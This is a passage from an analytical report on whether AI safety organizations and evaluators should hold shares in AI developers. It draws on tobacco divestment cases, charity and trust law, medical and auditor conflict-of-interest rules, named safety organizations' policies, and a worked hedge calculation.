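The foundation nevertheless made two exceptions. It would not own shares in companies whose profits depended on conduct it found "egregious", and gave this as its reason for owning no tobacco stocks. It conceded that avoiding these stocks had probably not changed the companies' behaviour. It also would not own shares that created a conflict of interest for Bill or Melinda Gates.

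The British charity Comic Relief raises money from the public through televised events, so it had much more to fear from bad publicity. In December 2013 the BBC programme Panorama reported that it had invested £3 million in three tobacco companies in 2009. According to Civil Society's *Comic Relief coverage highlights charities' investment dilemmas*, this was about 3% of its £97 million portfolio and was held through managed funds. Nonprofit Quarterly reports that the charity's lawyers had tried to stop the broadcast, warning that it would "damage vulnerable people".

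Comic Relief announced a review the day after the programme. By May 2014 it had ruled out tobacco, arms and alcohol companies, according to Civil Society's *Comic Relief plans new investment policy 'in line with ethos'* (2014). Giving What We Can's *Arms, tobacco and Comic Relief* suggested that the outcry could do more harm than the investments. That may well be true, and it gives a charity that relies on public donations a good reason to avoid such shares.

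There seems to be no well-documented case of a cancer charity selling tobacco shares, perhaps because these charities rarely owned any.

### What does the law allow?

In English law, tobacco shares held by a cancer charity are the standard example of an investment that conflicts with a charity's purpose. The example comes from *Harries v Church Commissioners* (1992). Richard Harries, then Bishop of Oxford, wanted the Church Commissioners, who manage the Church of England's investments, to be stricter about companies in South Africa. The judge, Sir Donald Nicholls, refused the declarations Harries sought but set out principles that guided charities for the next thirty years.

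The High Court's *Butler-Sloss and ors v Charity Commission for England and Wales and anor* (2022) reviews those principles. Trustees should normally seek the best return, because a charity with more money can do more. But they should avoid an investment that directly conflicts with the charity's purpose, even if this is likely to be expensive. Nicholls thought it rarely would be, since excluding one industry leaves plenty of others. If the shares would only put off donors or the people the charity helps, trustees should weigh that damage against the cost of excluding the shares. They must not make moral statements at the charity's expense.

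It remained unclear whether Nicholls had banned conflicting investments outright. Two environmental charities, with assets of about £42 million and £22 million, took the question to court because they wanted to exclude companies not aligned with the Paris climate agreement. Their policy ruled out more than half of all listed companies. Mr Justice Michael Green decided that there was no absolute ban and that trustees may choose whether to exclude a conflicting investment, after weighing how likely and serious the conflict is against the likely financial effect. If they do this properly, they are not legally at fault, even if a court would have chosen differently. *Ethical Investment by Charity Trustees* reports that the court let the two charities adopt their policy despite the risk of lower returns.

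The two charities had already sold their fossil fuel shares, except for single shares that let them press companies on green policies at shareholder meetings. This weakens one of Yale's arguments for keeping its tobacco shares, that selling them would end its influence over the companies.

An English cancer charity could therefore lawfully keep tobacco shares if its trustees had a good enough reason. Mission hedging might be one, because trustees must use their investment powers to further the charity's purpose. But neither case concerned hedging, so a charity that tried it would be relying on general principles.

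Under American law, the test for an exclusion is whether it fits the charity's purpose and has a reasonable effect on its portfolio. Schanzenbach and Sitkoff treat the Sierra Club, an environmental group, as an easy case. They predict that a court would let it exclude fossil fuel companies even though this would not affect the companies and would leave its endowment less diversified. An exclusion that added 1% a year in costs and left only ten holdings would be harder to justify. Trustees would also struggle to justify a sale by its benefits to their reputation, which they can hardly measure.

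Blum and Daynard credit Harvard's sale of its tobacco shares to a campaign that included a radio advertisement quoting the university's president, Derek Bok, on social responsibility. Bok says his wife suggested selling and he acted on it the same day. Schanzenbach and Sitkoff regard his account as nearly an admission that Harvard breached its legal duties, since nobody assessed the costs. Johns Hopkins had a better defence, because its trustees judged tobacco shares incompatible with the university's work on preventing disease.

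Schanzenbach and Sitkoff apply the same test to a charity that buys extra shares for a nonfinancial reason. A lung-cancer foundation could argue that a tobacco hedge advances its work financially, a justification that American trust law recognizes. But trustees must also diversify except in unusual circumstances, so a small hedge would be much easier to defend than a large one.

A charity has more freedom in deciding whether to accept gifts. Schanzenbach and Sitkoff believe that courts would treat that choice as an operating decision and defer to the board, whereas the stricter investment rules apply once the charity owns the assets. A safety organization could therefore turn down Anthropic shares for almost any sensible reason. If it accepted them, the duty to diversify would give it a good financial reason to sell and require a strong case for keeping a large block.

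### Why did almost nobody hedge?

Roth Tran, who suggested tobacco shares as a hedge for lung-cancer foundations, acknowledged that foundations do not generally invest this way. The health institutions that sold their tobacco shares acted before she made this argument, so they were not rejecting it. The AMA sold 34 years before her first draft, and Comic Relief changed its policy the year before the draft. Few of them could have used her advice anyway. The AMA's shares belonged to a retirement plan, so gains from higher cigarette sales would have funded doctors' pensions rather than anti-smoking campaigns. Harvard and Comic Relief spent most of their money on work that does not become more urgent when people smoke more. An anti-smoking charity with its own endowment would be the natural candidate for a tobacco hedge, but there is little public record of what such charities owned.

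Concern for reputation best explains what the AMA and Comic Relief did, since both defended their holdings until the publicity became too damaging. It explains the Gates Foundation's refusal to own tobacco less well, because the foundation did not rely on public donations and had withstood heavy criticism over its oil shares. Its founders apparently did not want to profit from cigarettes. Roth Tran accepts distaste as a real drawback of owning a stock, and the AEA article gives the example of an anti-tobacco group whose founder's parents died of lung cancer.

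Pressure can also come from inside an organization. The AMA's campaign began with its own junior doctors, and medical students joined it. A safety organization that bought AI shares might likewise have to win over its own researchers before it faced outside critics, especially if some of those researchers had left a frontier developer on principle.

Tobacco shares look better as an investment than as a hedge. The California pension system lost $3.7 billion by avoiding them over two decades, while the smoking rate among American adults fell by about half. A lung-cancer foundation that held them would have grown richer as smoking declined in the United States. This is only a rough test, because a hedge depends on how shares respond to surprises and tobacco companies also sell abroad. But it shows that an industry's profits can rise for years while the harm it does in a charity's own country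 falls.

Roth Tran also points out that a successful charity could weaken its own hedge. If investors expect a foundation to spend its tobacco profits on getting people to quit, the shares will rise less when smoking increases. AI safety organizations are probably too small for this to matter, unless their work leads to regulation.

### How far does the comparison with AI go?

Anti-smoking charities want people to stop using tobacco. Much like them, an organization that campaigns to end the training of frontier models would profit from the activity it wants to stop if it owned shares in AI companies. Under the principles in *Harries*, owning those shares seems to conflict directly with its purpose.

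Many safety organizations want developers to build AI more carefully, and a developer could in principle do that and still make money. Owning shares in such a company therefore doesn't conflict with a safety organization's purpose in the way that owning tobacco shares conflicts with a cancer charity's, so the case for selling has to rest on independence or reputation. People who think no current developer is safe will reject this distinction, including some donors and researchers whom a safety organization may need.

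Some safety organizations also need AI companies' cooperation, as medical schools needed tobacco grants. Philip Morris could threaten to withdraw a grant, but it could not put similar pressure on its shareholders. Harvard sold its tobacco shares but kept the grants, so the companies kept their leverage. A safety organization would make the same mistake if it sold its AI shares to prove its independence but still relied on a developer for free tokens and access to models.

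Tobacco is also far easier to leave out of a portfolio than AI. It made up about 1% of the AMA's pension fund and 3% of Comic Relief's investments, while AI-linked companies make up nearly half of the S&P 500. Nicholls found it hard to imagine a charity whose conflicts would leave it with too few investments. A safety organization that excluded every AI-linked company would come closer to that situation than a cancer charity that excluded tobacco, though the *Butler-Sloss* decision suggests that English trustees could still exclude those companies.

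An organization that switched to a ready-made ethical fund could end up with more money in AI than before. Schanzenbach and Sitkoff give the example of Fidelity's sustainability index fund, which has a third of its money in Nvidia, Microsoft and Alphabet, while the three largest holdings in Fidelity's fund for the whole US market make up less than a fifth of it. The sustainability fund also charges $95,000 a year more on a $100 million investment. An organization that set up its own exclusion list would have to keep enforcing it as managers and funds changed, which most of the universities that sold their tobacco shares failed to do.

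The comparison is weakest for evaluators. A charity that treats lung cancer does not certify cigarettes or tell the public which tobacco company is safest. The AMA's tobacco shares made it look hypocritical, but they gave nobody a reason to doubt that smoking causes cancer, because the evidence was overwhelming by 1981. An AI evaluator judges a particular company's model, often after private tests that outsiders cannot repeat, so owning shares in a developer could make people doubt the evaluator's findings.

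A closer parallel is the money that the pharmacy chain Walgreens raised for the American Cancer Society. When health organizations publicly urged drugstores to follow CVS and stop selling tobacco, the society did not sign their letter. A critic, Peter Bach, argued that its financial ties to Walgreens had made it reluctant to challenge the company. The Cancer Letter's *ACS Calls on Drug Stores to Stop Tobacco Sales* reports that Walgreens had raised more than $6 million for the society in a year by asking customers for a dollar each, and that the society had given awards to the company's chief executive. The society did call on drugstores to stop selling tobacco, and its head, John Seffrin, denied that the donations had bought Walgreens permission to sell it. But outsiders could not tell whether the society would have signed the letter without the money.

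## Which rules and safeguards exist for institutions that own shares in the firms they study?

American auditors may not own any shares in a company they audit, but American universities may own shares in a company whose drug they are testing. The main federal rule on conflicts of interest in medical research doesn't require universities to report these shares, even when they are worth millions of dollars. AI safety organizations do work that resembles both auditing and research. Their published policies mostly follow the universities' model, with rules about what staff own and little or nothing about what the organization owns.

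### Medical rules for researchers and institutions

Since 1995, the US Public Health Service, which includes the National Institutes of Health (NIH), has had a conflict-of-interest rule for the research it funds. The rule applies to investigators, the people who design, conduct or report a study. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2018), an investigator has a significant financial interest in a listed company if its payments over the past year and the investigator's shares in it together exceed $5,000. The shares of spouses and dependent children count too. An investigator with $3,000 in consulting fees from a company and $2,500 in its shares is therefore over the limit.

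Crossing the limit doesn't end the study. Investigators disclose their interests to their own institution (Federal Register, 2011), which must publish and enforce a written policy for managing those interests, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Responsibilities of Institutions regarding Investigator financial conflicts of interest*. But a university that owned $50 million of the same company's shares would not have to report them under this rule. The Public Health Service deliberately left institutions out, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Conflict of Interest in Medical Research, Education, and Practice* (2009), which urged NIH to write rules for them. When the government revised the rule in 2011, it kept the duty to disclose on investigators.

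The best-known case of an institutional conflict happened under the 1995 rule. In 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old with a rare liver disease, died in a gene therapy trial run by a University of Pennsylvania institute. The university owned equity in Genovo, a company with rights to the institute's discoveries. The institute's director, who had founded Genovo, also owned shares in it. The rule covered the director's shares but not the university's. Nobody has shown that either holding caused Gelsinger's death, but the university had to defend its conduct of the trial while owning part of a company that stood to gain from the research.

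In 2008 the Association of American Medical Colleges and the Association of American Universities proposed that an institution with a financial conflict should not run a study on human subjects unless it can make a compelling case for an exception. Under the University of Rochester's policy, for example, the case is stronger if many institutions are running the study, if Rochester's part in it is small or passive, or if its researchers are essential and hard to find elsewhere. So few groups have the skill and access to test an unreleased AI model that nearly every evaluator could claim to be essential, and a safety organization that copied this exception would probably use it every time.

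The two associations also wanted universities to keep research decisions separate from financial ones. In an AAMC survey, 94% of the institutions that replied had separated responsibility for research from responsibility for investments. Only 38% had a policy on the institution's own financial interests, though another 37% were writing one. Almost a quarter of the existing policies did not cover shares in listed companies.

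The University of Michigan's *U-M ICOI Policy*, one of the more recent policies, requires the university to identify, disclose and review any financial interest of its own that may affect its research, or may reasonably appear to. These interests include gifts, royalties, equity and contractual rights to acquire equity. A safety organization could adopt this wording almost unchanged.

The Institute of Medicine, then part of the National Academies, thought an institution's board should decide how to handle the institution's conflicts of interest. Senior managers are poor judges of these conflicts because their own reputations often depend on raising money. They can also easily excuse a conflict because the gains pay for research or patient care. The Institute therefore recommended a standing committee of the board that has no members with relevant conflicts, includes at least one expert from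 outside the institution, and reports publicly every year. It conceded that nobody inside an institution is completely independent of its finances, though board members are further from the daily pressure.

An institution can have a conflict of interest without owning shares. The National Academies describe a National Kidney Foundation project that recommended raising patients' hemoglobin levels, which would require higher doses of the drug epoetin. Epoetin's manufacturer, Amgen, had founded the project and was its primary sponsor.

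Some medical societies limit such funding directly. In 2006 the Society for General Internal Medicine reported that no more than 10% of its operating budget could come from health companies, and no more than 5% from any one of them. For research and education about specific diseases or medical products, it would accept no money from companies or from nonprofits that companies largely fund. The rule on nonprofits is unusual because it considers where a donor's money comes from.

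Financial independence from industry can be expensive. The American Academy of Family Physicians expected 42% of its income to come from drug companies in its 2006–2007 budget, much of it from advertisements. It calculated that without any industry money, members' dues would have to rise by about $600, to about $1,000 a year.

### Auditors may not own any

The US securities regulator is much stricter with auditors. Its independence rule (SEC, 2021) bars accounting firms, the staff who matter to an audit, and their immediate families from any direct investment in the client, including shares, bonds and options. Roth Tran suggested that a charity could use options to hedge without becoming an owner, but an auditor who tried this with a client would break the rule.

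Indirect investments break the rule only if they are material, meaning large enough to matter. Staff and their families may own up to 5% of a diversified fund that invests in the client. The SEC counts an auditor's stake in another entity as a direct investment in the client if the auditor helps make the entity's investment decisions, or if the entity is undiversified and has at least 20% of its investments in the client.

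Auditors can inherit a client's shares or accept them as an unsolicited gift, but must get rid of them as soon as practicable, and within 30 days of both knowing about the shares and having the right to sell them. A safety organization that followed this rule could therefore accept Anthropic shares during a lockup. If the lockup ended on 17 May 2027, it would have until mid-June to sell the shares. It would still have a conflict of interest until it sold them, and the exception wouldn't cover shares it had asked donors to give.

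| Rule or recommendation | What it restricts | Threshold | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public Health Service | Investigators' payments and shares | More than $5,000 in a listed company | The investigator's institution |
| AAMC and AAU, 2008 | Human-subject research at an institution with a conflict | Any institutional conflict, unless there is a compelling case for an exception | A standing committee of the institution |
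| Institute of Medicine, 2009 | Financial interests of the institution and its senior officials | Any that could unduly influence its work | A board committee with an outside member |
| SGIM, 2006 | Income from health companies | 10% of the budget, or 5% from one company | The society |
| SEC | Auditors' investments in clients | Any direct investment, or a material indirect one | The SEC |

Universities can decide for themselves that their conflicts of interest are acceptable. Only auditors have an outside body, the SEC, that can overrule them. The SEC judges independence partly by appearance, asking whether a reasonable investor who knew all the facts would think the auditor impartial.

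The auditors' rule suits organizations that evaluate one developer at a time. It doesn't suit an organization that campaigns for industry-wide regulation, because the rule would allow it to hold an index fund whose value that regulation could still affect.

RAND, a policy research institute, warns its researchers in *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Public Health Service-Funded Research* that more than $5,000 in mutual funds focused on the healthcare sector may count as a significant interest. An S&P 500 fund has nearly half its money in AI-linked companies, so by similar reasoning it might count as a sector fund for someone who recommends AI legislation.

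### METR's rules on money from developers

Like auditors, METR judges the work of particular companies, but its published restrictions concern donations more than investments. METR refuses money from AI companies and their staff, as well as donations made "at the direction of frontier AI company employees". So an Anthropic engineer can't give to METR through a donor-advised fund, even though the fund's sponsor legally owns the assets.

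METR seems to have tightened this rule. It was once open to donations from AI company employees who weren't senior decision-makers, as long as these gifts made up less than half of its funding. In March 2026 it was reportedly still refusing money from companies and their executives, with no mention of other staff. If the change came after that, METR gave up employee donations just as that source of money became very large.

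METR's rule depends on where donors work rather than on which shares they own. An engineer who resigned from Anthropic with $50 million of shares could apparently donate the following day, while a new employee with no shares could not. METR also accepts donations recommended by Jaan Tallinn's adviser, the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The rule is reasonable because a developer has more influence over its current staff than over anyone else, but METR's income can still depend on the value of AI shares.

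METR promises to mitigate conflicts of interest where possible and to disclose any remaining ones in its reports on the companies concerned. It gives the details in a separate policy. It doesn't mention investments in its public description of its funding.

Apollo Research, which also tests AI models, takes nearly the opposite approach to fees. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) explains that Apollo generally asks clients to pay a fair market price, so that evaluation can grow into an established industry. The fee can't depend on the result. Apollo refuses other grants and investments from organizations it evaluates, and keeps anyone with a financial interest in a developer off that developer's evaluation. This is close to how auditors work, except that the published norms don't cover shares Apollo itself might own.

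### Coefficient Giving and the Future of Life Institute

Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* mostly covers its staff, who may not trade shares in companies on a restricted list or trade on confidential information. Those who investigate grants must also keep a list of their personal and financial ties and update it at least once a year. The legal team then consults the leadership and recommends a remedy, ranging from telling the people who approve the grant about the tie to removing the investigator from the grant.

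The policy restricts trading, which normally includes selling. An employee who arrived with shares in a company on the list might therefore have to keep them, which would leave the conflict of interest in place. The public summary doesn't name the companies. Index and mutual funds are exempt, as they were in the organization's earlier *Conflict of Interest Policy*, from when it was called Open Philanthropy.

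Coefficient defines a conflict of interest as one between a person's private interests and official duties. This definition leaves out the biggest financial interest behind its grants, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's Anthropic stake, which may be worth more than $10 billion. Coefficient's policy summary says staff must disclose a gift worth more than $50 if they can't politely refuse it, but it has no rule about the stake. The policy is about staff conduct, and the stake probably belongs to a different nonprofit, but Coefficient could still tell its grantees how much of the money behind their grants is in AI companies.

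The Future of Life Institute's *Conflict of Interest Policy* (2024) is a conventional charity policy, designed mainly to stop directors, officers and staff from profiting at the institute's expense through their pay or contracts with companies they own. People with a potential conflict tell the board what they know and leave the room. The remaining directors decide whether the conflict is real and, if so, whether the transaction is in the institute's interest.

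The definition covers Tallinn's AI investments, because it counts any financial interest that might influence someone's judgement as a potential conflict. When the board discusses a campaign against Anthropic, he should presumably disclose his stake and let the other four directors decide whether he can take part. Under the Institute of Medicine's stricter recommendation, he couldn't sit on a committee that decided whether his own institute's endowment should hold AI shares.

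The policy doesn't cover what that endowment may hold. It generally exempts people whose mutual fund has a small stake in a particular company, but has no rule for a fund with large holdings across the whole industry. The Future of Life Institute is far stricter about income, since it refuses donations from governments, large technology companies and AI developers. Its accounts are already audited every year, so publishing a list of its main investments would take little extra work.

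### Selling on receipt, caps and outside managers

The simplest safeguard is to sell donated shares immediately. The organization then holds cash, so later changes in the share price don't affect its budget. Selling also gives up the hedge the shares provided, but that hedge matters less to an organization whose funders already own AI shares.

An immediate sale might be legally awkward for an evaluator that had confidential information about the developer. An intermediary can solve this by receiving the shares instead. METR recommends donating stock through every.org, which passes the donations on in unrestricted batches, so METR probably never has to decide when to sell. An organization that sells shares on receipt can still hope for another gift from the same donor, so one that depends on gifts from Anthropic's employees would still have a reason to please them.

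A cap limits how much an organization can lose from a single decision. An organization with 2% of its endowment in one developer would lose no more from a damaging report than the index-fund holder in the earlier example. The board would have to enforce the cap as prices change, because a 2% holding becomes 5.8% of the endowment if the shares triple and everything else stays flat. Selling the excess in a boom isn't a problem for a mission hedger that spends the proceeds, since it wants the cash then anyway.

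But people who distrust an evaluator for owning a developer's shares may not care whether it owns 2% or 20%. Suppose that owning any AI shares at all makes the organization's work 1% less effective. In the two-future example with a correlation of 0.3, the best holding of 25% would still have a net benefit of 0.1% of the endowment, but a 10% holding would leave the organization 0.3% worse off than owning nothing. A small holding can therefore be the worst choice, because it causes most of the embarrassment while providing little hedge. This may be why auditors have a limit of zero for direct investments rather than a low percentage.

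Outside managers can keep investment decisions away from researchers, as most of the universities in the AAMC survey had done. If the managers choose from thousands of companies, the researchers may not know whether a harsh report will cost the endowment anything. This protection disappears once the board asks the managers to hedge against fast AI progress, because everyone then knows roughly what the managers will buy. It also doesn't help a campaigner, because anyone can guess that a large stock portfolio in 2026 contains a lot of AI stock.

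### Blind trusts and separate holding bodies

In a blind trust, a trustee manages the assets without telling the beneficiary what they are. Politicians use such trusts so that they can't favour companies they own. A blind trust works only after the trustee has replaced the original assets, because the beneficiary knows what those were.

A blind trust is a poor way to deal with a well-publicized gift of one company's shares. If an Anthropic founder gave a safety organization $10 million of stock through a blind trust, the staff would know that the trust still held the shares during the lockup, because the trustee couldn't sell them. After the lockup, they would have to guess whether the trustee had sold. A director who thought there was a 50% chance of a sale would still expect a damaging report to cost the organization half as much as it would have during the lockup. The trustee could remove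 the doubt by announcing the sale, but then the organization might as well have sold the shares itself.

An organization with a blind trust also can't tell its readers what it owns, because it doesn't know. Readers may suspect that it knows more than it admits.

A more promising option is a new nonprofit with its own board, which could accept the shares, decide when to sell them and make grants to the evaluator. It would have to be independent in practice. By the SEC's reasoning, a body that the evaluator controls is no different from the evaluator's own account, so the evaluator shouldn't appoint the nonprofit's directors or advise on its investments.

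The evaluator's budget could still follow the share price. If the holding body owned only Anthropic shares and paid out 5% of their value each year, a 40% fall in the share price would cut the evaluator's grant by 40%, just as if it owned the shares itself. A fixed grant of $500,000 a year would prevent this for as long as the holding body could afford it. But the evaluator would get no extra money when AI progress was fast, so the holding body would have to spend its gains on something else.

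### Recusal and disclosure

Recusal works well when one researcher owns shares in one developer, and Apollo, Coefficient and the Future of Life Institute all use it in some form. It doesn't work when an institution's endowment holds the shares, because every employee benefits from the endowment and no unaffected colleague can take over.

The whole organization can still step aside and let another group do the evaluation, which is the effect of the AAMC and AAU presumption. Anthropic has named only three outside evaluators, so a rule that removed one could make the testing less thorough. It would therefore be better to sell the shares than to lose the evaluator.

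Disclosure is the easiest safeguard to adopt and belongs in any policy, though readers tend to correct too little for the conflicts they learn about. METR promises to disclose conflicts in the relevant report, which is better than listing them in a tax return because readers see them while deciding what to believe.

The size of the interest matters too. The Institute of Medicine complained that many patient groups named their corporate donors without revealing what share of their income they provided, which made the risk of influence hard to assess. METR's public list of supporters also names donors without giving amounts. Transluce's disclosure is much more useful because it gives the percentage of its revenue that comes from each developer's employees.

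METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) discloses a conflict of interest that doesn't involve shares. Its appendix says that Anthropic had the right to veto the review's publication. The review was still critical. METR agreed that the model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but thought Anthropic's own evidence was inadequate to show this.

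Anthropic requested no redactions and did not use its veto. It had allowed METR to say publicly that a review was under way, so people would probably have noticed if the review had never appeared. An organization that can't yet sell its shares could similarly announce the holding and a schedule of sales before it begins an evaluation, so that outsiders will notice any departure from the schedule.

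### A 12% loss of effectiveness cancels the hedge

If the organization still loses some trust despite these safeguards, it can compare that loss with the value of the hedge. In the original two-future example, the best hedge gives the organization a budget of 150 if progress is fast and 50 if it is slow, and is worth as much as a 14% larger endowment.

Now suppose that owning the shares makes every dollar less effective. Developers may share less information, officials may discount the findings, or researchers may soften them. Let f be the fraction of its effectiveness that the organization keeps. The hedge breaks even when:

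½ × 3 ln(150f) + ½ × ln(50f) = ½ × 3 ln(100) + ½ × ln(100)

Collecting the terms gives 2 ln f = −0.262, so f = 0.877. A loss of about 12% cancels the hedge's benefit. Multiplying gives the same answer, since 1.14 × 0.877 is almost exactly 1.

Twelve percent is the work of three people at an organization with 25 researchers, or slightly less than one report for an evaluator that publishes eight a year. If officials ignored one of those eight reports because the evaluator owned the shares, the evaluator would have done better without the hedge.

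This is also the most favourable case for hedging, because it assumes that AI shares follow AI progress perfectly.

| Correlation between AI shares and AI progress | Best holding | Value of the hedge, as extra endowment | Loss of effectiveness that cancels it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 14.0% | 12.3% |
| 0.5 | 42% | 3.2% | 3.1% |
| 0.3 | 25% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| 0.2 | 17% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

At a correlation of 0.3, an evaluator could tolerate officials ignoring at most about one report in 90, or one every eleven years at eight reports a year.

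Nobody has measured how much effectiveness a safety organization would lose by owning AI shares, and the loss must differ a lot between organizations. For a group that publishes mathematical proofs or experiments that anyone can rerun, it could be close to zero. For an evaluator that tests models in confidence, a loss of only 1% seems optimistic. The loss may also come mostly in futures where AI companies are richest and most controversial. If it occurs only when progress is fast, the break-even point in the original example rises to 16%, because the organization stays fully effective when progress is slow.

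### Should funders own the shares instead?

AI shares can work as a hedge no matter which organization owns them, as long as the gains reach safety work in time. Distrust does the most harm to organizations whose findings the public cannot check. Funders could therefore own the AI shares while evaluators own none. Foundations have conflicts of interest too, but they rarely have to certify that a particular model is safe.

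The field would lose almost nothing if funders held the AI shares and evaluators held none. Suppose a funder has $90 million, an evaluator has $10 million, and the best AI holding for the two together is 25% of their combined assets. The evaluator can put its whole endowment in government bonds if the funder raises its own AI holding from 25% to 27.8%, which keeps the total at $25 million. In practice, the funder may not need to buy anything, because the field's largest donors already seem to own more AI shares than the hedge requires.

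However, the arrangement protects the evaluator only if the evaluator doesn't depend on that funder. A funder's portfolio can expose an evaluator to AI shares more than its own endowment would. Depending on a funder also carries a risk that owning shares doesn't, because the funder can refuse to renew a grant.

The auditors' rule offers a rough benchmark for when grantees' indirect exposure to AI companies through their funders should cause concern. It treats an auditor's stake in an undiversified entity as a direct investment in a client if the entity has at least 20% of its money in that client. Grantees don't own their funders, so the rule would not apply directly. But if a critic's estimate is right, Anthropic makes up about 59% of Good Ventures' portfolio, nearly three times the auditors' threshold.

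The funder could pay evaluators fixed grants set several years in advance and let its other grants rise and fall with the shares. Suppose it gives away $50 million a year, with $10 million going to evaluators and $40 million to technical research. If AI shares make up half of its assets and their price halves, its giving falls by a quarter, to $37.5 million. The evaluators still get $10 million, and research funding drops by 31%, to $27.5 million. If the shares rise by 50% instead, research funding grows by 31%. Extra money is probably most useful in technical research when progress is fast, and outsiders can check the results of such research more easily.

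A fixed grant protects the evaluator only until the money runs out. In the grant's last year, a director may start to think about what the funder owns and how it will react to the next report. The evaluator could reduce this pressure by limiting how much it accepts from any one funder with a large AI holding. With a limit of 20% of income, a foundation with half its assets in AI shares would expose the evaluator to only 10% of any change in the shares' price. That limit is still much looser than SGIM's limit of 5% from a single health company, but an evaluator with few possible funders might struggle to meet a stricter one.

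Funders would also have to reveal what they own. As long as Moskovitz and Tuna keep the details of their Anthropic stake private, the groups they support can't tell the public how much of their income depends on Anthropic, even if they want to.
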